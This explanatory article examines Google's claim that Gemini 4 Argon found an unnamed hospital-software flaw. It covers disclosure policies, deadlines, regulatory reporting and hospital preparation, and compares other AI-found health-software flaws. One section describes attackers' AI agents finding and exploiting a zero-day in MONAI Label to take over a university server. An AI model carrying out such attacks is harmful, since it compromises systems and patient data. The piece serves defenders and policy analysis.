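Google has published a more informative comparison before. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 separate confirmed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript code, including ten that Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 had not detected. In this case, Google named the target and the other models and gave the total number of flaws found. The article does not include how many attempts each model had, or how many flaws the other two found that 3.5 Flash Cyber missed.

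HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, took another useful precaution when it tried Anthropic's Mythos on its own code. HackerOne's *Project Glasswing* says the company compared Mythos with earlier models in two independent harnesses, so that a quirk of one harness could not explain the result. Mythos found a larger share of the flaws than the earlier models did, and a similar proportion of its reports were correct. The proportion of correct reports matters because a model can find more flaws simply by reporting more suspected ones.

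Google has given no such details for the hospital flaw, and it is unclear what "missed" means. An older model might have examined the faulty part of the product without noticing the flaw, never reached that part, or reported the flaw among dozens of false alarms, leading a reviewer to dismiss it along with them.

Argon is probably better than the earlier Gemini models at finding many kinds of flaws, given the Wiz tests and its strength in long tasks. How much better is uncertain, and the hospital case adds little evidence without the older models' names and the number of attempts. Google could publish both without revealing anything about the product or its vendor. If an older model had a 20% chance of finding the flaw per attempt, it would fail 14 independent attempts in a row only about 4% of the time, so 14 failures with the same tools and budget as Argon would be fairly strong evidence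 that the older model's chance was well below 20%.

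## Why is the vendor unnamed, and what follows a private report?

Zorz reports no reason from Google for leaving the vendor unnamed, but coordinated disclosure could explain it. Under this practice, security researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw privately and the public later, normally after a fix or a deadline. If the hospital flaw had no fix on 30 September, most researchers would have withheld the product's name, as Google did, and many would have said nothing about the flaw until a fix was ready.

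### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers Northfield's missing password check and suspects that the mistake is in the program itself. The researcher has to reach someone at the vendor who handles such reports, but a small vendor may not have one. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative tries the contacts on the vendor's website or writes to likely addresses, such as ones beginning with "security" or "support".

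*Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, asks researchers to make a good-faith effort to work with the vendor before going public. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* also lists coordinators among the participants in disclosure. These third parties can help when a vendor does not answer or when a flaw affects several vendors.

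The vendor then tries to reproduce the flaw on a test system and works out which versions have it. It may decide that the report is wrong or that the problem is not worth fixing. If a vendor refuses to issue a patch, the policy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, is to publish the technical details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer (Google Project Zero, 2019).

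If the vendor accepts the report, its programmers write and test a patch. Project Zero's researchers often suggest one, and they have seen first attempts that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. Google says Argon can write patches, so Wiz might include one in its report. The vendor would still have to check that the patch did not stop blood-test results from reaching the wards.

An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers, often the vendor itself, assigns one to the flaw. It can reserve the number early and leave the public entry empty, so the hospital flaw may already have a number that outsiders cannot connect to it. Finally, the vendor releases the patch and an advisory that gives the product, the affected versions, the severity and the remedy.

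If Argon found the flaw on a hospital's live system through Scan for Good, Wiz would need to tell that hospital as well as the vendor, and the hospital could take the affected page offline the same day. Other customers would probably have to wait for the vendor. Project Zero, at least, normally declines to share its reports with affected organisations, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

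### Silence or an early warning

The argument for silence is that until a patch exists, a public description helps attackers more than hospitals, whose only option may be to switch the product off.

Project Zero keeps a flaw private only until a set deadline, then publishes it even if there is no patch. Its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors decide when to publish, and many fixes took more than six months, while some flaws were never fixed. Attackers were regularly finding the same flaws, so they often already knew about the ones researchers and vendors were keeping private. The team says publishing has little effect on attackers, because turning one of its typical reports into a working attack takes much more work, and anyone able to do that could usually find another way in.

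That defence fits the flaws Project Zero studies better than it fits some flaws in hospital software. A stranger who learned of Northfield's missing password check could exploit it without further research. Project Zero notes that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer the ones that take little extra work. There is no public information on how much work it would take to exploit the flaw Google says Gemini 4 Argon found.

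As a middle course, the finder can name the product early without describing the flaw. Project Zero announced a trial of this approach in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Willis describes this as an alert that does not give attackers a blueprint.

The trial mainly addresses flaws in components. A chip maker may fix its driver months before a phone maker adds the fix to its phones. With early notice, the phone maker knows to ask for the fix. Hospital products also contain other companies' components, so they could face the same delay. Willis concedes that when only the vendor can act, naming it early may bring it unwelcome attention without this benefit.

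Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. Google's hospital announcement did the opposite, giving the severity but not the product. If Google had also named the product, attackers would have learned that a particular hospital product had a critical flaw that exposed personal information, which is more than they learn from a Project Zero notice. Project Zero's trial is therefore a weak precedent for naming the vendor at Argon's launch.

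Naming the vendor is much more useful once there is a fix. In November 2026, US hospitals responded to a federal warning about a flaw that Oracle had patched in Java, a widely used programming platform. Their technology teams searched internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for the flaw, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). Nothing connects that flaw with Google's finding, but the hospitals' response shows what they can do when they know what to look for.

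AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret for long. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that failed within hours because others had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within a day. The article also reports Anand's recommendation that researchers push for deadlines shorter than 90 days.

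If earlier frontier models really could not find the flaw Google reported, few outsiders were likely to find it in September. But two weeks after the announcement, Google opened Argon to the public with guardrails, and OpenAI's Astra scores about as well as Argon on security tests. Secrecy therefore probably protects hospitals less each month.

### Which deadline applies?

Neither Zorz nor Bruce reports which disclosure policy governs the hospital flaw, so no deadline is known to apply. There are several candidates.

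Google's general policy is to notify vendors immediately and publish details after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor releases a fix. If the deadline falls on a weekend or a US public holiday, it moves to the next working day. Google can also delay publication if the vendor has scheduled a patch for the 14 days after the deadline. When attackers are already using an unpatched flaw, Google shortens the period to seven days. It reserves the right to move any deadline in extreme circumstances.

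Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy gives users time to install a patch. If the vendor issues one within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details. For example, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77.

Project Zero's trial of naming affected products early almost certainly does not cover the hospital flaw. If it did, and Wiz had reported the flaw by 30 September, the product's name would have been public by about 7 October. The trial's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, contained no health software when Project Zero updated it on 3 November. Google's Big Sleep team follows the same trial but keeps a separate list.

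A finding made through Scan for Good would most likely fall under the programme's own terms on testing scope and disclosure, which Luttwak and Nagli mention in their launch post. Those terms may differ from Google's 90 days, even though Google owns Wiz. Wiz's *Security Disclosures* covers only flaws that outsiders report in Wiz's own site and products.

The table shows how much the choice of policy matters. It assumes that the vendor received the report on 30 September 2026, the day of Google's announcement. For comparison, it includes the Zero Day Initiative and CERT NZ, the New Zealand government's cyber response team.

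| Policy | When details could appear |
|---|---|
| CERT NZ, 45 days | 14 November 2026 |
| Google, 90 days | 29 December 2026 |
| Google, with the full 14-day extension | 12 January 2027 |
| Project Zero, if a patch comes out on day 90 | 28 January 2027 |
| Zero Day Initiative, 120 days | 28 January 2027 |

The date Google reported the flaw to the vendor is not public. If Google followed its own rule of immediate notification, it told the vendor no later than 30 September, and an ordinary 90-day period would end by 29 December. If it reported the flaw on 1 September, for example, the period would have ended on 30 November.

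Vendors usually meet such deadlines when Project Zero sets them. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days, or about 85%, and another 238 during the 14-day extension. Google had granted longer exceptions in only ten cases. The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. But Project Zero mostly deals with companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Samsung. A small vendor of hospital software could well be slower, especially if it had to test the patch with many hospitals' equipment.

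### What outsiders could check about PHP2Shell

Three weeks after the Argon launch, Wiz disclosed another serious finding very differently. On 21 October, Tzadik and colleagues published details of PHP2Shell, Wiz's name for the vulnerabilities in the PHP programming language. They named the product and gave two CVE numbers (CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619), a top severity score of 9.2 and the range of affected versions, which went back to PHP 5.4. The patch came out the same day.

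A website owner could compare the version on the server with the list and install the patch. Programmers could read the patch, since PHP's source code is public. Readers could also check Wiz's account against other sources, because PHP's maintainers published their own notice, and so did OpenAI and the security company Calif, which had helped with discovery, coordination and checking the patch. OpenAI competes with Google, so its agreement is stronger evidence than another statement from within Google would be. Cloudflare, Microsoft and other large providers had prepared temporary protection for customers who could not patch immediately.

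Outsiders could measure the repair. On 27 October, Wiz's Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) reported that the daily number of vulnerable machines they could see on the internet had fallen by about 67%, and the number of organisations with at least one such machine by about 48%. These figures come from Wiz's own monitoring and don't distinguish between machines that were patched and machines that were taken offline. Changes in what Wiz scanned could also have affected the figures, but another company that scans the internet could check them by running the same count.

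Nobody can do any of this for the hospital flaw without the product's name. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, though, because Wiz published the PHP findings only when a patch was ready, and the hospital flaw may have been at an earlier stage on 30 September. PHP is also free software that anyone can inspect, while a hospital vendor may send its patches only to paying customers. Even so, PHP2Shell shows that Wiz can thoroughly support a claim of AI-assisted discovery when it waits for the fix.

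### What the vendor must tell regulators and customers

A vendor may have few legal duties to tell anyone about a flaw that nobody has exploited. Those duties depend largely on whether the product counts as a medical device, which Google's phrase "healthcare software" doesn't make clear.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded most hospital administration software and many electronic record systems from this regulation. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers seeking authorisation for internet-capable devices to have a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure. They must also patch, as soon as possible, critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. The section sets no fixed deadline for telling hospitals.

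A separate FDA rule requires a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a health risk to report the correction within ten working days of starting it. In guidance from 2016, the FDA said it would not enforce this rule for a serious cybersecurity flaw that has caused no known deaths or serious injuries, provided the manufacturer tells customers within 30 days of learning about the flaw, distributes a fix within 60, and belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats.

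That timetable may not apply to a flaw that only exposes data, because the guidance defines patient harm as physical injury or damage to health and expressly excludes the loss of confidential information. If strangers could read Northfield's test results but not change them, the vendor could reasonably conclude that the 30-day and 60-day periods did not apply. The periods probably would apply if strangers could alter a result that a doctor might act on.

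The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected products sold in the EU, but it exempts medical devices covered by EU device regulations. It therefore applies mainly to the administrative software that US device rules leave out. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, less than three weeks before Google's announcement. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. It must also inform affected users.

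Reporting an unexploited vulnerability to the authorities is voluntary. From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about fixed vulnerabilities once an update is available, though they may delay this for good reason. So if nobody has exploited the hospital flaw, the vendor could probably have stayed publicly silent through the end of 2026 without breaking either set of rules, though its contracts with hospitals might require more disclosure.

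The vendor may also have told its customers without saying anything publicly. Wiz's policy for flaws in its own products is to notify affected customers before publication if they need to act. A hospital vendor could do the same, although a notice to hospitals around the world would be hard to keep private.

### Was the announcement advertising?

Schneier's main objection to Project Zero's trial was that Google is not neutral, because it gains when it finds and publishes flaws that reduce confidence in competitors' products. Project Zero also publicises Google's own delays, which answers part of the objection. On its list of 3 November, five of the six reports that had passed their deadlines without a fix concerned Google's Android and Pixel products.

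Google named no competitor in the hospital announcement, but it used the flaw to promote a model it was about to sell. A company could easily exaggerate a finding that nobody outside the company can check.

The usual reason given for not naming the vendor is that silence protects patients until hospitals have installed a fix. That is a good reason to withhold the product's name, but a poor reason to announce the flaw without it, since the announcement gave hospitals nothing to act on. At best, it may have encouraged some of them to apply for a free scan.

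A flaw also cannot stay secret until every hospital is safe. Hospitals that run the software themselves need a notice before they will install a patch, and attackers can study the patch as soon as they get it. Finders often don't know when users are protected anyway. Project Zero's list has a column for the date each fix first reached a user's device, and most of the entries are "Unknown".

The advertising objection is therefore stronger, at least as a criticism of the timing. Google could have waited for the patch, as Wiz did with PHP, or published the date of the report, the deadline and whether the vendor had confirmed the flaw. None of these details would have pointed attackers to the product. CISA already advises Scan for Good, so Google might also have asked the agency to confirm that a report existed.

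### No known follow-up by early December

As of early December 2026, Google and Wiz appear to have published nothing more about the flaw, and no vendor appears to have come forward. This would be expected if a 90-day period began in mid or late September. The vendor could also have fixed the flaw in October, because its advisory need not mention Google or Argon, and a vendor that hosts its own product may fix it without a public notice.

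A hospital-software advisory from the autumn can be reliably linked to Google's 30 September announcement only if Google, Wiz or the vendor states that both concern the same flaw. Google's description is so broad that many unrelated flaws would match it. Even an advisory that credited Wiz would not be enough, because Wiz reports many flaws. A wrong guess could harm a vendor's reputation or lead hospitals to investigate the wrong product.

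## What does an unnamed flaw mean for hospitals and patients?

A hospital cannot patch a flaw until it knows which product is affected, but it can still prepare. Other flaws from 2025 and 2026 suggest how much preparation helps.

### Why one flaw can reach many hospitals

Many hospitals buy their software from the same few vendors. One of the largest is Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, which makes electronic health record software. In early 2025 someone broke into its old Cerner systems and compromised patient data from dozens of hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *13 health systems affected by Oracle Health data breach* (2026). The hospitals could do little to protect these systems because they belonged to the vendor. *Top 3 Healthcare Cyber Threats in 2026*, by two security advisers at the American Hospital Association, lists weaknesses at suppliers among the three biggest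 threats.

Christian Dameff and Jeff Tully, who run a centre for healthcare cybersecurity at the University of California San Diego, gave a similar warning at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they said mergers have made health care more dangerous because an attack on one vendor or hospital chain now affects many others. They also blamed a 2009 US law that paid hospitals more the sooner they adopted electronic records. Hospitals connected their systems quickly, and security was not a major consideration.

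Connections between hospital programs make a flaw harder to contain. At Northfield, the invented hospital with the missing password check, the blood-test program might take orders from the records system and send results to the wards, the billing office and a patient app. An intruder who gets into one program may be able to reach the others. If the IT staff switch off the blood-test program, the wards stop getting its results.

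Old equipment adds to the problem, because a hospital may keep using a scanner after the maker of its operating system stops issuing patches. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a warning about the combination of old devices, heavily connected systems and tired staff. Hospitals are also short of money, especially in rural areas, where Dameff says they lose a lot of money and depend on their communities to stay open. Such a hospital is unlikely to employ someone just to read security notices.

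Even a hospital with enough staff can't always install a patch right away. The emergency department never closes, and someone has to check that the new version still works with the laboratory's machines. Security measures can also get in the way of care, a point made in the title of Zorz's (2026) interview with Evangelos Markatos of the University of Crete, *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors*.

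The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare is the usual example of how far damage can spread from one company. Change handles payments between US healthcare providers and insurers, and at the time it processed roughly half of the country's medical claims. Criminals used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Many providers stopped receiving payments, and some had to reduce services. The attackers also stole data, and in July 2025 Change gave the US Department of Health and Human Services a final count of about 192.7 million people affected, more than half the US population.

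The head of Change's parent company told Congress that the attackers used a stolen password to get in through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity. The case is therefore evidence that relying on one company is dangerous, but it is weak evidence about software flaws. It is also close to a worst case, because Change itself held so many people's data. If hospitals run the product in Google's claim on their own machines, an attacker would have to break into each hospital's systems separately, though automated tools could make that quick.

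### Leaked records and delayed treatment

Google said the flaw exposed personal information, so the most direct danger is that someone reads or copies it. If the information includes medical records, a thief could use a patient's name, birth date and insurance number to get treatment or bill for it. The patient may then be billed for care they never received, or find a stranger's diagnosis in their file, which could mislead a doctor.

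A patient can replace a stolen bank card but not a medical history. In 2020 an extortionist emailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and threatened to publish notes from their sessions unless they paid about €200 in bitcoin. The first theft of records happened nearly two years earlier. Most leaks probably do less harm to each person, but patients can rarely tell which leak led to a fraud, so the total harm is hard to estimate.

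An outage causes harm much faster. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances, tell people to stay away from its main hospital and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

Patients at other hospitals can suffer as well. Dameff, Tully and their colleagues studied hospitals near four in San Diego that were hit by ransomware in 2021. The median time in the waiting room rose by 48%, the number of patients who left without seeing anyone rose by 128%, and visits in which patients left against medical advice rose by 50%. A 2024 study found that people with cardiac arrest did worse at hospitals near one hit by ransomware than elsewhere. Both studies concern ransomware, and the first covers one attack in one city,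 so they are a poor guide to what a data leak would do.

Google's description doesn't suggest that the hospital flaw could stop a hospital from working. But many attacks, like the one on Change, combine theft with disruption, and responding to a leak can also interrupt care. If Northfield switched off every program Google might have meant, it would cause a small outage, probably with no benefit.

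### Before the product has a name

Northfield could start by writing to every vendor whose software holds personal information. It could ask whether the vendor has received a report from Google or Wiz, and whether a fix is on the way. Some vendors will refuse to answer, but the letter takes little effort and might prompt a vendor to warn the hospital early.

An inventory takes more work. It should give each product's version, what information it holds, who hosts it and whether outsiders can reach it. Ideally it would also list each product's components, because a flaw may be in code the vendor took from someone else. The need for such a list became urgent in October 2022, when the US health department told hospitals to prepare for a critical patch, due on 1 November, to OpenSSL, which many programs use to encrypt their communications. AONL (2022), the professional body for nursing leaders,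 quoted John Riggi, the AHA's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that such components are "often out of view" of hospitals' security teams. Riggi called for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, for medical devices and other essential technology.

Hospitals in that case knew the patch date and that the flaw was in OpenSSL, which was enough to start checking their systems for it. By the time the patch came out, OpenSSL's developers had lowered the severity from critical to high. A hospital that had rushed to prepare might have felt misled, but its list of systems that used OpenSSL would still help with the next flaw.

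The most useful step is probably to take programs off the public internet if outsiders do not need them. This protected Southfield, the second invented hospital, and it works against outsiders whichever product has the flaw. Some programs must stay online, such as a booking site for patients.

Northfield should also keep its logs, the records of who opened what and when. If the vendor named the product in January 2027, Northfield would need its logs from September to find out whether anyone used the flaw around the time of Google's announcement. It would no longer have those logs if it deletes them after 30 days.

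Routine updates matter because an emergency patch can depend on them. In October 2025 Oracle warned of a flaw in its E-Business Suite, which organisations use for tasks such as accounting. AHA's *Hospitals That Are Oracle Customers Urged to Take Immediate Action* (2025) quotes an FBI official who told customers to stop what they were doing and patch. But SDAHO's *Critical Oracle E-Business Suite Vulnerability Requires Immediate Action* (2025) explained to hospitals in South Dakota that the patch required an update from October 2023. Customers who had skipped the older update had to install both in an emergency.

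SDAHO's other advice depended on knowing which product had the flaw. It told hospitals to shield particular servers from the network, look for the signs of intrusion Oracle had published, and call the FBI if they suspected a break-in.

Staff can rehearse for an attack without knowing where it will come from. *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes a report recommending that doctors and nurses train for cyberattacks the way firefighters train for major fires, even if they expect attacks to be rare.

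### Java4Shell, a flaw with a name

In November 2026, US hospitals began patching a Java flaw that researchers call Java4Shell. An attacker could use it to crash a program or, under some conditions, take control of a server without a password. CISA warned of it on 17 November, and Oracle released fixes the same day. No source connects it with Google's hospital finding.

CISA called the flaw critical in its alert, although the flaw's CVSS score, 8.1, counts as high. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, reports that CISA gave the CVE number and told organisations to patch internet-facing systems first. CISA also told them to look for copies of Java inside other companies' products. Inquisitr adds that these copies may not appear separately in an inventory. Where organisations could not patch immediately, CISA suggested temporary measures, such as restricting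 access for people who had not logged in.

A hospital that uses Java is not necessarily in danger. Silverman (2026) explains in *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* that the risk depends on the version, the processor and whether a program passes outsiders' data to the faulty part. A technician can use those details to rule out some machines and concentrate on the rest.

On 18 November, one day after the warning, the AHA's Riggi said hospital technology departments were racing to "patch before they hack". The association, which represents hospitals, knew of no effect on their operations apart from the patching itself. Its account is good evidence that hospitals had started patching, but nobody yet knew how many had finished or whether the flaw affected Oracle's own health-record systems.

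Oracle's fixes did not cover everything a hospital runs. If a vendor has built Java into its product, the hospital usually has to wait for that vendor's update. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on their updates on 19 November.

By then attackers had begun trying to use the flaw, though nobody had confirmed a successful attack. Calif, the company that found the flaw with the help of AI, had developed a first working attack in two hours. It did not release its attacks on specific products, to give users time to upgrade.

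In Reuters' *Governments warn Java flaw leaves computer systems open to hackers* (2026), an engineer at the security company Surfshark says that frequent, rapid patching "makes systems less stable". The same week, an internal update at Apple caused an outage of several services. A similar outage in a hospital could delay treatment, so it makes sense to try a patch on one machine first, even when CISA calls for immediate action.

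### The recall of IntelePACS

Regulators can also act once they know the product. Hospitals use IntelePACS, a program made by Intelerad, to store and view medical scans. In November, Yesil (2026) reported in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* that the FDA had issued a Class 2 recall of the program because of a security flaw. An attacker could use the flaw to take over an administrator's session, change or delete scans and lock staff out. No source links this recall with Google's announcement.

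A software recall rarely means that hospitals must stop using the product. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches, and imaging could continue. Hospitals therefore learned the product's name before a fix existed, which many security researchers would normally avoid. Naming the product that early is easier to defend here because hospitals could reduce the danger themselves, and because an altered scan could lead a doctor to treat the wrong condition.

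Class 2 is the middle of the FDA's three recall classes and covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have a small chance of causing serious harm. The class reflects the danger to patients' health rather than the flaw's technical severity, which a CVSS score measures.

Yesil's short account does not give the affected versions, but FDA entries for software recalls usually do. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module* (2025) covers an earlier, non-security calculation fault in the same product. It lists the manufacturer, the module, the affected versions ("5-6-1-P23 and later") and a device identifier that a hospital can compare with its own records. Intelerad began that recall on 5 February 2025 and the FDA posted it on 21 February, so a hospital that relied on the public list alone could have learned of it 16 days late.

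### When must a hospital tell its patients?

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, requires hospitals to tell patients about a breach of their unencrypted health information. The health department's rule defines a breach as acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing the information in a way that the law does not permit and that compromises its security or privacy. A vulnerability alone is not a breach, so hospitals do not have to tell patients about one under this rule.

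It is less clear whether an exposure counts as a breach. Under the law, giving outsiders access to information is a disclosure, so Northfield's open results page might count as one even if nobody could prove that a stranger had looked. Northfield would then have to presume a breach unless it could show a low probability that anyone had compromised the information. It would have to consider at least how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually viewed or took it, and how far Northfield had reduced the risk.

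| What Northfield learns | Must it tell patients? |
|---|---|
| The program has a flaw, but outsiders could never reach the page | No |
| Outsiders could reach the page, but complete logs show that none opened it | Probably not |
| Outsiders could reach the page, and Northfield has no logs | Probably, unless other evidence shows a low risk |
| A security researcher opened one patient's result and reported the flaw | It depends on the assessment |
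| A stranger copied the results | Yes |

The researcher's case could matter for Scan for Good because confirming a flaw may involve seeing a real record. If the researcher had the hospital's permission, or looked at one record and deleted any copy, the hospital could often conclude that the risk was low.

A hospital must tell patients about a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also tell the health department within the same period. It can report smaller breaches once a year. Dameff says these reports contain too little information to help experts understand the attacks, and Tully objects that US rules focus on privacy and neglect the need to keep services running.

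When a vendor is breached, it has up to 60 days to tell the hospital. The hospital's 60 days usually start only then, so patients may wait about four months even if both meet their deadlines. They can wait longer. Oracle Health asked hospitals to delay telling patients about the Cerner breach during the investigation, and some health systems were still sending notices almost a year after the break-in.

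## What else has AI found in health software, and who is using it?

In at least four cases in 2026, including Google's, AI found serious flaws in health software. The products in the other three cases have been publicly identified, so outsiders can verify more of the details. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records systems, searched its own code with a model from Anthropic. AISLE, a security company, searched OpenEMR, a free records program. In the fourth case, attackers' AI agents found a flaw in a medical-imaging tool and used it to take over a university's server.

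### Epic's search of its own code

Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, confirmed at a customer meeting in August 2026 that the company belonged to Project Glasswing. Through the project, Anthropic lets selected organisations look for flaws with Claude Mythos, a model it had not released to the public. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM*, Anthropic started with 50 partners in April and added others, including healthcare organisations, in June.

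Martin said Epic had run AI models on its several hundred million lines of code, and that they found things its own experts could not see. He said the models combined unrelated problems into a "novel attack path", and that each new model did this better than the last. Luttwak and Nagli of Wiz make much the same argument about settings that become dangerous in combination. Martin's talk adds a second company's support for the idea, but he gave no example that anyone can examine.

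Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, later told a conference about the vulnerabilities. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) dates her remarks to September and relies largely on the New York Times. Times reporter Christopher Rowland said Mythos had found that an intruder could potentially reach patients' data undetected. The model did not establish whether the intruder could also change records, which would be worse. Rowland imagines someone deleting penicillin allergies from thousands of files, leaving doctors unsure which files to trust.

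According to some reports, Epic halted most product development to make repairs. In Hook's account, Faulkner announced a pause in only "certain new elements" of development. The repairs may still have been a large effort, but the milder version is safer to repeat.

Coverage of the flaw has also cited a figure of 320 million patient records. Epic says that more than 195 million people use MyChart, its app for patients. Both numbers could be right, since many patients never open the app. But 320 million is close to the US population, and Hook reports that Epic had only about 44% of the US market for acute-care hospital records in 2025. The larger figure therefore probably includes patients abroad, people who also have records in other systems, or people whom Epic counted at more than one hospital. It indicates how widely hospitals use the software, not how many people's data an intruder stole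 or could have reached.

Epic has been sending hospitals the fixes. Martin told hospital IT teams to expect a "higher-than-usual number of urgent security fixes". Neither Hook nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of flaws, their severity scores or the share of hospitals that have installed the fixes.

Epic's admission is good evidence that the flaws existed, because a company has little reason to invent serious flaws in its own product. It is weaker evidence that Epic found them before anyone else did, because if an intruder could get in undetected, a hospital's logs might look normal after a theft.

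No public information connects Epic with the flaw that Google reported. The two cases are easy to confuse because The New York Times published its story on 30 September, the day Google announced Argon.

### OpenEMR

OpenEMR is free software that clinics, including many in poorer countries, use for records, appointments, prescriptions and billing. In April, AISLE (2026) announced that its AI analyser had found 38 vulnerabilities in the program that now have CVE numbers. Attackers could have used them to read and rewrite information about patients and medical staff. OpenEMR's maintainers patched all 38. AISLE does not name the model behind its analyser.

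The headline of AISLE's announcement calls all 38 flaws critical, but the text rates some of them only high or moderate. Two received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. Readers can spot the exaggeration only because AISLE published the scores, and Google has not published one for the hospital flaw.

The rest of AISLE's account holds up well. SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* gives the same count, and the flaws have public catalogue entries. Brady Miller, who runs the OpenEMR Foundation, confirmed that the analyser had found dozens of vulnerabilities. Miller has some interest in the matter, since OpenEMR now uses AISLE's tools, but it would be strange for him to exaggerate his own project's mistakes.

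### The attack on MONAI Label

Research teams use MONAI Label, a free server program, to label medical scans and train imaging models. On 20 November 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had used AI agents to find a zero-day in MONAI Label.

Amazon learned of the attack because the attackers made the same mistake as Northfield and left their control server on the public internet without a password. Amazon's investigators found the server on 10 September and could read the instructions and the full history of what the agents had done. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the server ran Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing. The operator supplied the targets, universities in East Asia, and told the agents to gain control of a server, but the agents chose the steps themselves.

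Most of the campaign failed. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it began on 8 September and ran for about 48 hours. The agents failed to get into one university's database after 16 hours, and into another server after trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations. But on the server running MONAI Label, they went from first mapping the program to writing files on the machine in about 11 minutes. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that full control came later, in a separate session.

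Greig writes that the attackers then breached a second university the same way. The Hacker News says that Amazon believes this but has not confirmed it, so only one takeover is certain. Greig mentions no theft of scans or patient records. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attackers have links to China, based on the language of their instructions, their clock settings and their choice of targets. It has not tied them to a named group or a government.

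Amazon contacted the program's maintainers, who corrected the source code on 19 October. On 21 November users still had no corrected version to install, and the newest release dated from 2024. The flaw, CVE-2026-133968, has a CVSS score of 9.8. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November and gave federal agencies until 26 November to deal with it. Unless a new release appeared by then, an agency had to shield its servers from the network, apply the source code fix on its own or stop using the program.

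This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can find and exploit an unknown flaw in medical software with little human direction, because it comes from the attackers' own records and the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. It is weaker evidence of danger to hospitals, since MONAI Label is a research tool and the server belonged to a university.

Medical software is one of many targets. Greig reports that Google's researchers have seen attackers use Cairn against US aerospace companies, and that a criminal group has used it against online shops. In May, The Next Web covered an earlier Google report of a zero-day exploit that attackers had made with AI.

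### How the cases compare

| Product | Finder and AI | Possible harm | Fix | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed hospital software | Google, with Gemini 4 Argon | Exposure of sensitive personal information | Unknown | Google's statement |
| Epic's records software | Epic, with Anthropic's Mythos | Undetected access to patients' data | Epic is sending hospitals fixes | The vendor's own admission, with few details |
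| OpenEMR | AISLE, with its own analyser | Reading and rewriting of records | Patches for every flaw AISLE reported | CVE entries, and confirmation from the maintainers |
| MONAI Label | Attackers, with agents run by Cairn | Control of a server | Corrected source code, but no version to install by 21 November | The attackers' records, and confirmation from the maintainers |

The table leaves out Wiz's two earlier hospital cases, which concerned single hospitals' systems, and Java4Shell, a flaw in a general programming platform.

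Of the four claims, Google's has the least public support, partly because OpenEMR and MONAI Label are open-source projects, which normally publish their security notices. Epic is a fairer comparison because it sells its software, and it has also published few technical details. But when Martin warned of urgent fixes, Epic's customers knew the warning applied to them and could arrange for staff to install the fixes. Bruce's readers in hospital management learned only that an unnamed product had a critical flaw.

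### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Defenders arguably have an advantage because they can search first and repair flaws at the source. Epic has all of its own code and had early access to a model that most attackers could not use. Once Epic fixes a flaw, every hospital that uses its software can install the fix. Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH supply nearly 75% of US electronic health records, according to an analysis that Hook cites, so thorough searches of these three companies' code could protect a great many patients.

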